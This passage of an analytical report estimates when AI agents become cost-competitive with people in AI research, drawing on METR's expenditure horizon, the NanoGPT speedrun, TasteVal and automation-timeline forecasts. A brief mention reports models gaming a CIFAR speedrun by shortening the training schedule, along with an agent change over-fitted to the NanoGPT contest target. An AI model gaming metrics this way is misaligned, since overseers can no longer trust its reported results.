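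Measuring this directly would be expensive. At parity, a single run on a 27-hour task could cost up to $4,050, and METR's usual six runs up to $24,300. At $2 per million tokens, each run could use about 2 billion tokens, 40 times AISI's higher limit. AISI is developing ways to forecast performance at high budgets from cheaper runs. These methods will work only if they can predict the budget at which returns start to fall.

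## The spending level at which people overtake agents

Research is often open-ended. After making a training program 1% faster, an engineer or an agent can look for another 1%. Agents have been much cheaper than people on pass-or-fail tasks, but on open-ended work, whether an agent or a person is better value depends on how much further spending on each would still improve the result.

METR's expenditure horizon, a measure from July 2026, is meant for this kind of work. It is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Above that budget, the person achieves more for the same money.

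### Where the curves cross

To find the expenditure horizon, an evaluator needs a problem with a continuous score, such as the running time of a program. The agent and the person start from the same point, and the evaluator plots each one's improvement against dollars spent. The agent's curve typically rises quickly and then flattens, while the person's rises more slowly but keeps rising.

Suppose a person gains 1% for every $2,500 spent. An agent gains 0.8% from its first $500, reaches 1.2% at $3,000 and then stops improving. At $500 the agent is well ahead, because the person would gain only 0.2%. At $3,000 they are level, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. At $10,000 the person would gain 4% and the agent still 1.2%.

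The dollars have to cover experiments as well as tokens and wages. Testing a change to a training program requires running the program on graphics processors (GPUs), and this can cost more than the agent's tokens. An agent that tests 1,000 ideas at $5 each spends $5,000 even if its tokens are free.

### Why a second run adds little

If an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, it might seem that running it twice would give twice the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why it usually won't. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. The agent is a robot that picks quickly but reaches only the low apples, while people are slower and can reach all of them:

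apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the dollars spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term is the number of low apples that remain, and the second is the number of high ones.

Suppose the agent can reach 10% of the apples (λ = 0.1), and people pick at a rate of 0.01 per $1,000 while the agent picks at 0.5, fifty times as fast. Each would then pick about 10% of the apples for $10,500, which is the expenditure horizon. Another $10,500 would add 9% if spent on a person but only 0.05% if spent on the agent, because almost no apples within its reach remain.

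Making the agent twice as fast would lengthen this horizon by less than 1%. Doubling the share of apples the agent can reach to 20% would lengthen the horizon to about $22,300.

A company should stop the agent long before the horizon, at the point where the next dollar gains more if it goes to a person:

switch point = (1 ÷ r_A) · ln( λ(r_A − r_H) ÷ ((1 − λ) · r_H) )

In the example, this is $3,400. By then the agent has picked 8.2% of the apples. A person would need $8,500 to pick as many, so the company has saved $5,100, which METR calls the cost saving. It reflects an agent's economic value better than the expenditure horizon does, but METR finds it harder to estimate, probably because it depends on the slopes of both curves. The two measures are close when the agent makes nearly all its gains at once and then stops.

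A lab's bill for agents may therefore be a poor measure of what they contribute. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, shows that if a company spends on agents until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar, spending divided by value equals the elasticity of value (not of the time horizon) with respect to spending. Each dollar spent on agents then returns $10 on average at an elasticity of 0.1, and $2 at 0.5. Cunningham expects agents to have the lower elasticity because, broadly, they either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

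The model also predicts that each new generation of agents brings a one-time jump in progress, after which people go back to making progress at their old rate. Agents could keep improving their successors without people only if there were enough undiscovered improvements that are slightly too hard for current agents to find.

The horizon should be shorter on a problem that other agents have already worked on. Earlier human work doesn't affect the horizon in the model, because people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate. This assumption is doubtful, since people also tend to take the easy improvements first.

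### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than 2. The Muon optimizer, first developed for the contest, is now used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. But the contest model has only 124 million parameters, so success on it may not carry over to models of commercial size.

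For the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records. They recalled spending 142 hours on six of them, for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% of speedup. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code changes and discussions, which gave about 10 hours per 1%. The contributors' total for their six records was 1.58 times Claude's, so METR scaled Claude's estimates up by that factor, to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

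This figure is rough. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the judge estimated about 7. Both methods leave out the research behind ideas borrowed from papers and the time of people who tried but never set a record. One contributor also mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and discussion over the year, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. The six records averaged 24 hours each without such time, so including it could double the estimate.

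METR left out the contributors' GPU bills too, but these were small. One contributor spent about $3,000 across all 18 records, or $170 per record.

The cost of a 1% speedup stayed roughly constant while the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, which supports drawing the human curve as a straight line over a short range. Before January 2025, a 1% speedup cost only about $200, because contributors were mostly adopting known techniques.

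METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78 of March 2026, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run had a budget of $10,000 for tokens and GPU time over five days, with access to 32 GPUs. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes will find some that only look faster. METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

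Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300. These speedups are worth one or two typical human contributions. At METR's rate, a person would achieve a 1.5% speedup for $3,750, so an agent that spent the full $10,000 to achieve it would cost more than twice as much.

Each doubling of spending on the newer models added roughly the same speedup, even at thousands of dollars, so they did not reach a hard limit like the one in the apple-picking model. People still overtook them, because doubling a person's budget doubles the gain.

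The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted about 70% of them. The acceptable changes produced only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, or speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads data, which gave a speedup of about 0.4%. One rejected change, which froze part of the network once the error came within 0.001 of the contest's target, was too specific to that target. The agents mostly adjusted settings, and the maintainer thought such changes were less useful for other models.

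### How much depends on the price of human progress

METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher human cost. The agent's speedup at the point where people overtake it, shown here for Opus 4.8, is the horizon multiplied by the speedup a person achieves per dollar.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's speedup at the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
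| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.12% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.3% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.4% |

A tenfold change in the human cost moves Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR argues that the speedup at the crossing is more stable than the horizon. This is true between $2,500 and $10,000, where the agent's curve is nearly flat. At $1,000 per 1%, however, the person overtakes the agent before it has made most of its gains. If unrecorded thinking time doubles the human cost to $5,000, the horizon would be around $7,000. (The $14,400 figure appears to extend the flat end of the curve, since runs spent only about $10,000.)

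METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient, because agents had constant access to many GPUs and ran more experiments than they needed. It doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizon much, since agents would reach the same ceiling at lower spending. This seems right at METR's central estimate of human cost, because people overtake the best agents where the agents' curves are already fairly flat.

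Contamination is a problem when agents start from older records. In runs that began from a November 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed improvements it already knew from later in the contest, so METR excluded those runs. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed knowledge of them. But METR doesn't know whether developers trained their models on the contest. Other agents had contributed to some records before number 78, which probably left fewer easy improvements.

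### From RE-Bench to TasteVal

Evaluators had seen people overtake agents at larger budgets before METR turned the crossing point into a measure. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin et al., 2024) compared agents with human experts on AI research problems, and *PaperBench* (2025) compared them on replicating AI papers. In both, agents did better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones. *RE-Bench* plotted scores against both time and money, but its cost figures left out the computing power for experiments.

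Newer models have made much more progress on a related NanoGPT contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs with 18 models, each run using eight H200 GPUs and no internet access. The agents started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in a day and 2,726 in 8.7 days, which closed 82% of the gap to the human record. Half of its gain came on the first day.

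At $2.50 per GPU-hour, Fable 5's best run used about $4,200 of GPU time, plus tokens. Whether a person would have been cheaper depends on which human cost applies. Fable 5 cut the number of steps by 17%. The same improvement by people would cost $43,000 at METR's rate of $2,500 per 1%, but $3,400 at the $200 per 1% of the contest's early days. The lower rate may be more accurate, because Prime Intellect found that all the winning ingredients resembled published methods. We can't find the spending level at which people overtake agents without a human cost for this contest.

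*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar difference between models in another contest, where the goal is to train an image classifier quickly. Fable set a new record, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening the training schedule.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave people and agents the same budget on eight new AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. Each run could use 40 hours on one H100 GPU and last up to 120 hours. The agents' tokens didn't count toward the budget. Both agents and experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the agents with the best human attempt at each task.

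The compute multiplier compares two runs by taking the final score of the weaker one and finding how much GPU time the stronger one needed to reach it. If an expert needed 40 hours of GPU time for a score that the agent reached in 20, the agent's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including GPU time and the separate coding agent. On the four tasks for which Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against money, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost throughout, so the experts never overtook it within the budgets tested. Jaffe and Sherburn also saw no clear evidence that a larger GPU budget would have changed this.

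Comparing this with METR's $3,300 would exaggerate how far the crossing has moved since July, because the two studies used different problems. Opus 4.8, which was tested in both, roughly matched the best experts' final scores on TasteVal for less than $300 a run, so its expenditure horizon there was probably at least $9,000. On NanoGPT, it started from a program that had already taken people about $250,000 worth of labor, by METR's estimate. The TasteVal tasks were new and probably had more easy improvements left.

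The trend across models on TasteVal is a better guide to progress because the tasks stay the same. Both columns below are scaled so that the best human attempts equal 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

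From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier almost tripled while the final score rose by 13%. Across the best models, the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. In the apple-picking example, making the agent faster hardly changed the horizon, but extending its reach changed it a lot, so the three-month doubling time is a poor guide to how fast expenditure horizons grow. Final scores may understate that growth, though, because a person might need many more hours to raise the best human score by another 14%.

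Agents can also use more tokens to reduce the compute they need for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, which raised its total cost by 53% and its compute multiplier by a factor of 1.38 (the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no effect). On a single GPU this isn't worth the money, because the extra thinking costs roughly $140 and would save about $28 of the $100 that 40 GPU-hours cost. If the experiments needed eight GPUs and the effect stayed the same, the saving would be $220, which is more than the thinking costs.

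TasteVal's tasks are easy to score, which favors agents. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They compared Opus 5.0 with experts who could see their scores, so its disadvantage against people under the same conditions may be smaller.

The tasks also didn't require much invention. None of the models' 540 final submissions, and none of the experts', contained a component that was new to the literature. Agents can therefore match people on these tasks without coming up with the kind of ideas that made Muon possible.

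The agents in Prime Intellect's NanoGPT runs didn't invent much either. Agents in Prime Intellect's earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on existing submissions, so this time it cut off their internet access. The agents knew that a better method than their starting point existed, but no run produced a fundamentally new one. The best run was 126 steps behind the human record after 8.7 days, so the agents may have been unable to find some improvements at that budget.

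### If the curves stop crossing

An agent that stays ahead of people at every budget has no expenditure horizon, because no spending level makes a person the better choice. A test can show this only up to the largest budget it includes. TasteVal's experts stopped after about $9,000 each, and a team with $100,000 might still overtake Opus 5.5.

The horizon becomes unreliable as the agent's rate of improvement per dollar approaches the person's, and it disappears if the agent keeps its lead because the rates are equal. For example, if a person gains 1% per $2,500 and an agent starts with a 1% lead but improves at 90% of that rate, the person catches up at $25,000. If the agent improves at 95% of that rate, the person catches up at $50,000. A small error in either rate can therefore double the horizon.

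Once the curves no longer cross, evaluators can compare the cost of reaching the same score. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 cost about 3% as much as an expert and scored slightly better on average. Evaluators can also describe agents by the cost of each further 1% improvement, as METR does for people.

METR says many definitions would count AI research as automated if agents stayed ahead of people across all of frontier AI research. Results on a few problems are far from showing such a lead, especially since NanoGPT and TasteVal have clear scores that are fairly cheap to check. Developers can't reliably judge some changes to how they train their largest models until they have spent millions of dollars on computing.

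Even then, people might be worth paying, because a person who uses agents may do better than a person or an agent working alone. The expenditure horizon compares only the last two. METR has not measured how well people using agents perform at different spending levels, which would require an experiment comparing people with and without AI help.

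## When automation of AI research becomes affordable

An agent may become able to do a task some time before it is cheap enough to use. The delay depends on how much the task costs when an agent first completes it and how fast that cost falls.

### From a cost ratio to a delay

Let m be the cost ratio when a capability first appears, and suppose the cost of that same capability then falls by a factor of f every year. After t years the ratio is m ÷ f^t, so it reaches cost parity after:

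delay in years = ln m ÷ ln f

There is no delay if m is below 1, as it was on METR's tasks, where Redwood Research measured a ratio of 3%. An agent that starts at three times human cost (m = 3) matches human cost in about 6 months if costs fall tenfold a year (f = 10). An agent that starts at ten times human cost takes about 2 years if costs fall threefold a year.

If m is the same for tasks of every length, all dates move by the same amount. The affordable horizon then trails the measured horizon by a constant interval and doubles just as fast. The gap widens only if longer tasks start out more expensive relative to people. Suppose the starting ratio grows as horizon^γ and is already above 1. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the ratio by 2^γ, which adds to the wait:

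extra wait per doubling = γ · ln 2 ÷ ln f years

With γ = 0.5 and f = 10, this is 1.8 months. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would then double only every 5.4 months for a buyer who won't pay more than a person costs.

These formulas treat the growth of horizons and the fall in costs as independent, but the two have common causes. Better training can let a model complete longer tasks and use fewer tokens on the ones it could already complete. If such improvements slowed, both rates would probably fall. Suppose both halved, so that the horizon doubled every 7.2 months and f fell from 10 to 3.2. The affordable horizon would then double every 10.8 months instead of every 5.4. Changing one rate while holding the other fixed therefore understates the range of possible dates.

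### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied to Ord's argument that high inference costs will persist, estimating that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold, or 5.2-fold a year.

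Several improvements make inference cheaper. Through distillation, developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one so that it matches much of what the large one can do. Newer models often reason in fewer tokens, better software reduces the computation needed for each token, and new chips make computation cheaper.

Epoch gives the example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would charge $5,000 for the work, the AI would match that price after one year, or after 1.4 years if its price fell fivefold each year.

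Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or more than 3.3-fold a year. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up* cites Epoch data for six benchmarks, on which prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Epoch considers its older price data poor evidence on this point because they leave out reasoning models and tasks where longer outputs help. Developers may also have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks.

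A discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* includes an estimate of a 16- to 26-fold fall per year, also based on benchmark scores. A participant thought this might be slightly high.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, looked for evidence from work that agents do. On RE-Bench, the cost of a given score fell about tenfold in the four months between two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a rate of 1,000-fold a year. Lifland discounted this figure because the improvement between those versions was unusually large. Jurkovic compared the older version with DeepSeek R1, which performed roughly as well, and found that the cost fell threefold in half a year after allowing for R1's longer outputs, or about ninefold a year, which is within Epoch's range.

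The table shows what different values of f mean for the wait, in months.

| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Wait if m = 3 | Wait if m = 10 | Extra wait per doubling if γ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 12.0 | 25.2 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 12.0 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 1.1 |

A value between 5 and 10 seems the most reasonable for agents, though nobody has measured it on tasks that take people weeks. Epoch thinks the fall might slow. Models below some size may not work well as agents however developers train them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured fall may overstate the real one.

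Cheaper tokens do little to lower the cost of AI research if most of the money goes on experiments, as it did in METR's NanoGPT runs. If an agent spends $8,000 on experiments and $2,000 on tokens, a tenfold fall in token prices lowers the total only to $8,200. The total will fall quickly only if agents need fewer experiments. TasteVal gives some evidence that they do, since its compute multiplier doubles every three months, which cuts the GPU time needed for a given score 16-fold each year. This may not hold for experiments that occupy thousands of GPUs.

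### Later than the trend

Ord expects practical use of agents to fall further and further behind METR's trend. That can happen only if m is near or above 1 for the best models and γ is positive.

Ord's highest hourly cost was $350 for o3, compared with $120 for a person, so the cost ratio m was 2.9. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, o3's full horizon would become affordable after six to eight months. Even on Ord's numbers, the wait for any one capability is fairly short. The larger concern is that this wait could keep growing as tasks get longer.

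Ord has another reason to expect costs to rise. Developers have improved recent models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Ord argues that this helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, which users must pay for every time. In OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics test, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If training on that scale is unaffordable, further progress has to come from longer outputs.

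Epoch accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that the cost per use can be significant in the short run. But it doubts the figure of 10,000, because the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis. The returns also depend on the training method. In another paper's much smaller experiments, additional training raised scores more than twice as fast with one method as with a common alternative.

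Someone who always needs the newest capability still faces Ord's problem even though costs fall, because they pay the starting price each time. But a forecast of when AI research will be automated concerns a particular set of capabilities, and the cost of those falls after they appear.

### In step with the trend

Redwood Research's analysis of METR's data implies that automating AI research becomes affordable as soon as AI is capable of it. This holds only if m stays below 1 up to the task length that automation requires. γ doesn't have to be zero, because a ratio of 3% can grow about 33-fold before it reaches 1.

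A working month is 6.2 times as long as the current 27-hour horizon. Starting from 3%, the ratio would exceed 1 at a working month only if:

γ > ln(1 ÷ 0.03) ÷ ln(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 1.9

Even a pessimistic reading of Ord's chart gives a lower value. The agents' horizons varied by a factor of about 15, and their lowest hourly costs by a factor of 100. If the agents with the longest horizons had also been the most expensive, γ would be about 1.7. But the correlation between horizon and cost was weak, so γ was probably much lower. AISI's data on token use suggest γ is between −0.3 and 0 if the price per token stays the same.

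The conclusion is less certain if agents are replacing experienced staff or doing much longer tasks. The ratio is 15% to 54% in the comparison with maintainers of METR's code, so a γ between 0.3 and 1.0 would be enough to delay month-long tasks. With a starting ratio of 3%, a γ of 0.6 is enough to raise the ratio above 1 for tasks of 8,000 hours, or four working years.

### Earlier than the trend

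A company that spends up to cost parity might reach a given horizon before METR's chart shows it. How much earlier depends on the budget elasticity between METR's spending and parity, which has not yet been measured. The company also needs a scaffold that can use the money and a cheap way to check the results.

Redwood Research estimated in April 2026 that agents' 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas as on METR's suite. It had expected the ratio to be about 4. Agents do well on such tasks because they can write their own tests and keep improving the program until it passes, so a mistake seldom ruins the project.

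That factor of 20 is weak evidence about spending, though. Redwood attributes most of it to the type of task and thinks better scaffolds would make only a moderate difference on METR's suite, where agents reach real limits in their abilities.

The next table gives the date, under each of the three positions, when AI can do a working month of checkable work at no more than human cost. Every row starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes it doubles every 3.6 months. The rows with a delay also assume f = 10.

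| Position | Cost ratio at 27 hours | Further assumption | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later | 3 | γ = 0.5 | July 2028 |
| Later | 1 | γ = 0.5 | January 2028 |
| In step | 0.03 | ratio stays below 1 | September 2027 |
| Earlier | 0.03 | elasticity of 0.1 up to parity | July 2027 |
| Earlier | 0.03 | elasticity of 0.65 up to parity | already reached |

In the last row, spending up to parity would give agents a horizon of about 260 hours today. The low measured ratios are strong evidence against the first two rows for tasks like METR's, and declining returns at large budgets are evidence against the last row. The best estimate is therefore mid-2027, and cost moves that date by a couple of months at most.

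The type of task may affect the date more than the inference budget does. Redwood estimated that agents' horizon on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies is a third to a half of their horizon on METR's suite. At the current pace of growth, this would delay the date when agents reach a horizon of one working month by 3.6 to 5.7 months.

### Research that is hard to check

Much of AI research is unlike the software tasks that agents do best. Redwood Research lists some similar work, such as writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building internal tools and testing prompts against a cheap benchmark. But checking a change to a full-scale training run requires expensive experiments. Other work requires judgment about which ideas to pursue and what the results mean.

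Redwood tried the same agent setup on both kinds of work. On two large software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. On a hard AI research task, improving something already well optimized, they made only as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments, were poor at deciding which ideas to investigate, and wasted time waiting for experiments to finish.

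In April 2026, Redwood thought AI systems were at least several years from using expensive resources as efficiently as the best human experts. AI systems seem to have reached that level much sooner on tasks with clear scores, judging by Claude Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal in October. The date of automation depends more on whether they are also this efficient in research without a clear score than on whether an agent costs 3% or 30% as much as a person.

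### Paying more than a person costs

Cost parity is a natural threshold for work that a company would otherwise pay people to do. AI developers may pay much more for agents than for people if agents get results sooner, or get results that people can't.

Suppose a research problem would take a person a month and cost $25,000, while an agent could solve it in four days for $75,000. By using the agent, the lab pays $50,000 more to have the answer 26 days earlier, or about $1,900 for each day saved. If the answer would make a cluster of 1,000 GPUs 5% more productive, and each GPU costs $2.50 an hour, every day of delay wastes $3,000 of compute. The agent is therefore worth using even though it costs three times as much as the person.

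To allow for this, let w be the highest cost ratio the buyer will accept:

delay in years = ln(m ÷ w) ÷ ln f

If f = 10, an agent that starts at ten times human cost takes a year to reach parity. A lab willing to pay three times human cost would wait only about six months.

Sometimes an AI's cost can't be compared with a human's because no human has done the task. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures intended to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. That money would pay for four months of an expert's time at $150 an hour, but experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Any cost ratio for this result would depend on a guess about how long people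 would have needed.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would be a 4,000-fold increase. But the growth does suggest that researchers aren't limiting agents to the low budgets typical of evaluations. It doesn't show that OpenAI pays more for agents than humans would cost for the same work, because researchers may be giving agents more work that is still cheap.

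Other companies can exhaust their AI budgets even when AI costs far less than human labor. IMD reports that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per person per month. That is 2% to 8% of the $25,000 that a month of labor costs at METR's rate, but the total bill was still $2.5 million to $10 million a month.

### When chips are scarce

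The delay formulas assume that a lab can buy as much inference as it wants at the going price. But the number of chips limits how many agents can run at once, and a lab that uses its chips for agents can't also use them for training or to serve customers. The true cost of an agent is what those chips would otherwise have earned, which may be well above the cost of running them.

Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the year to November 2026, total computing power grew 2.6-fold and capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

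Horizons are growing faster still, doubling every 3.6 months, or tenfold per year. If tokens per task grow as human time to the power 0.85, a task at the horizon needs about seven times as many tokens as one did a year earlier. With 4.6 times the capacity, the world could run about a third fewer tasks at the horizon at once. But each would contain ten times as much human work, so the total human work that agents could do would rise about 6.5-fold. This scarcity would limit how widely companies can use the best agents, but a leading lab could still give them to its own researchers.

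The supply of compute could tighten. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. In June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. Epoch nevertheless concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers.

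Redwood Research expects growth in computing power to start slowing within about three years because of limits on production or investment, and it already saw signs of a memory shortage in April. A shortage would raise the price of inference and so reduce f. It would also slow the training of new models, which is another way that horizons and costs depend on each other.

### How the AI Futures Project's forecasts treat cost

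The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems rapidly take over AI research. The group includes cost when it defines the milestones it forecasts, so its dates refer to automation that a lab could afford.

For the 2025 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. Their definition sets a far stricter test than cost parity. A company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

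Lifland and Jurkovic estimated separately how long it would take to reach the necessary cost and speed. In the version of their forecast based on time horizons, this added a median of 4 months, with an 80% range from half a month to 30 months. They kept the estimate low because METR's agents already cost about one-thirtieth as much as people in the median case, which agrees with the 3% that Redwood measured a year later. In a second version, which added up the gaps between benchmarks and real work, reaching the necessary cost and speed added a median of 6 to 7 months according to Lifland and Jurkovic, and 13.5 months according to a group of professional forecasters.

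By the delay formula, a 30-fold fall in cost takes about 1.5 years if costs fall tenfold a year. Jurkovic guessed that the first systems with the necessary skills would have to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour than an engineer, which would take one to two years at that rate. But Jurkovic thought developers might keep inference cheap all along, in which case there would be no delay.

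Lifland later found that this part of the forecast had mistakenly combined speed and cost in a way that made the requirement look too easy. If doubling an agent's speed is worth as much as having four times as many agents, running 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed is equivalent to about 27,000 times as much parallel labor. The corrected calculation gave 0.7 to 1.9 years, compared with Lifland's original median of 6.9 months.

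AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the superhuman coder with an easier milestone, the "automated coder". Automated coders working alone in a present-day AI company would have to be as productive as all its human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", also has to match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, using no more than 1% of the company's computing power for that work.

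A share of computing power converts into a cost ratio as follows:

allowed cost ratio = 5% × computing bill ÷ coders' pay

If a company spends 20 times as much on computing as on its coders, the limit allows automated coders to cost as much as the people they replace. If it spends 60 times as much, they may cost three times as much. A system that could do all the coding but needed half the company's computing power would not qualify until its cost had fallen tenfold. Because the project's dates already include this limit, adding the delay formula to them would count the cost of agents twice.

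The table gives recent forecasts from the project and others. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | median of mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | median of mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% chance by January 2030 |
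| Redwood Research | April 2026 | AI contributes more to AI research than people do | median of early 2031 |
| METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | about 2032 |

The April medians come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both forecasts earlier by about a year and a half. One reason was that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. If the 50% horizon is about four times as long as the 80% horizon, a one-year 80% horizon corresponds to a 50% horizon of 8,000 hours. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would reach that in the spring of 2029. Kokotajlo's median is earlier partly because he expects the doubling time to shrink.

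METR's date comes from *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model's two main uncertainties, which don't include the price of inference, are how to measure progress in algorithms and how much real work each increase in effective computing power automates.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier and began to condition them on progress being as fast as technically possible, with no government action to slow it. According to a reader's comment on Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, or before early 2029.

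The update also reduced the project's reliance on time horizons. It gave the most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to automated coder = doubling time × log2( (target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1) )

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 21 months, or about May 2028. The full model's target was 32, which would add 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used a lower target because AI systems can do some coding less efficiently than people and still be useful. The full model leaves this out.

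The current uplift is the least reliable input. Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, would move the date to the spring of 2030.

Measuring uplift doesn't require choosing a token limit, because engineers use whatever budget their company gives them. But if those budgets are growing, part of the rise in uplift comes from heavier spending, just as a rising token limit can steepen a time-horizon trend. The monthly doubling of agent use among OpenAI's researchers makes this a serious possibility. If budget growth accounted for half of the growth in uplift and then stopped, Kokotajlo's doubling time would lengthen from 5 months to 10, and the automated coder would arrive in early 2030 instead of May 2028.
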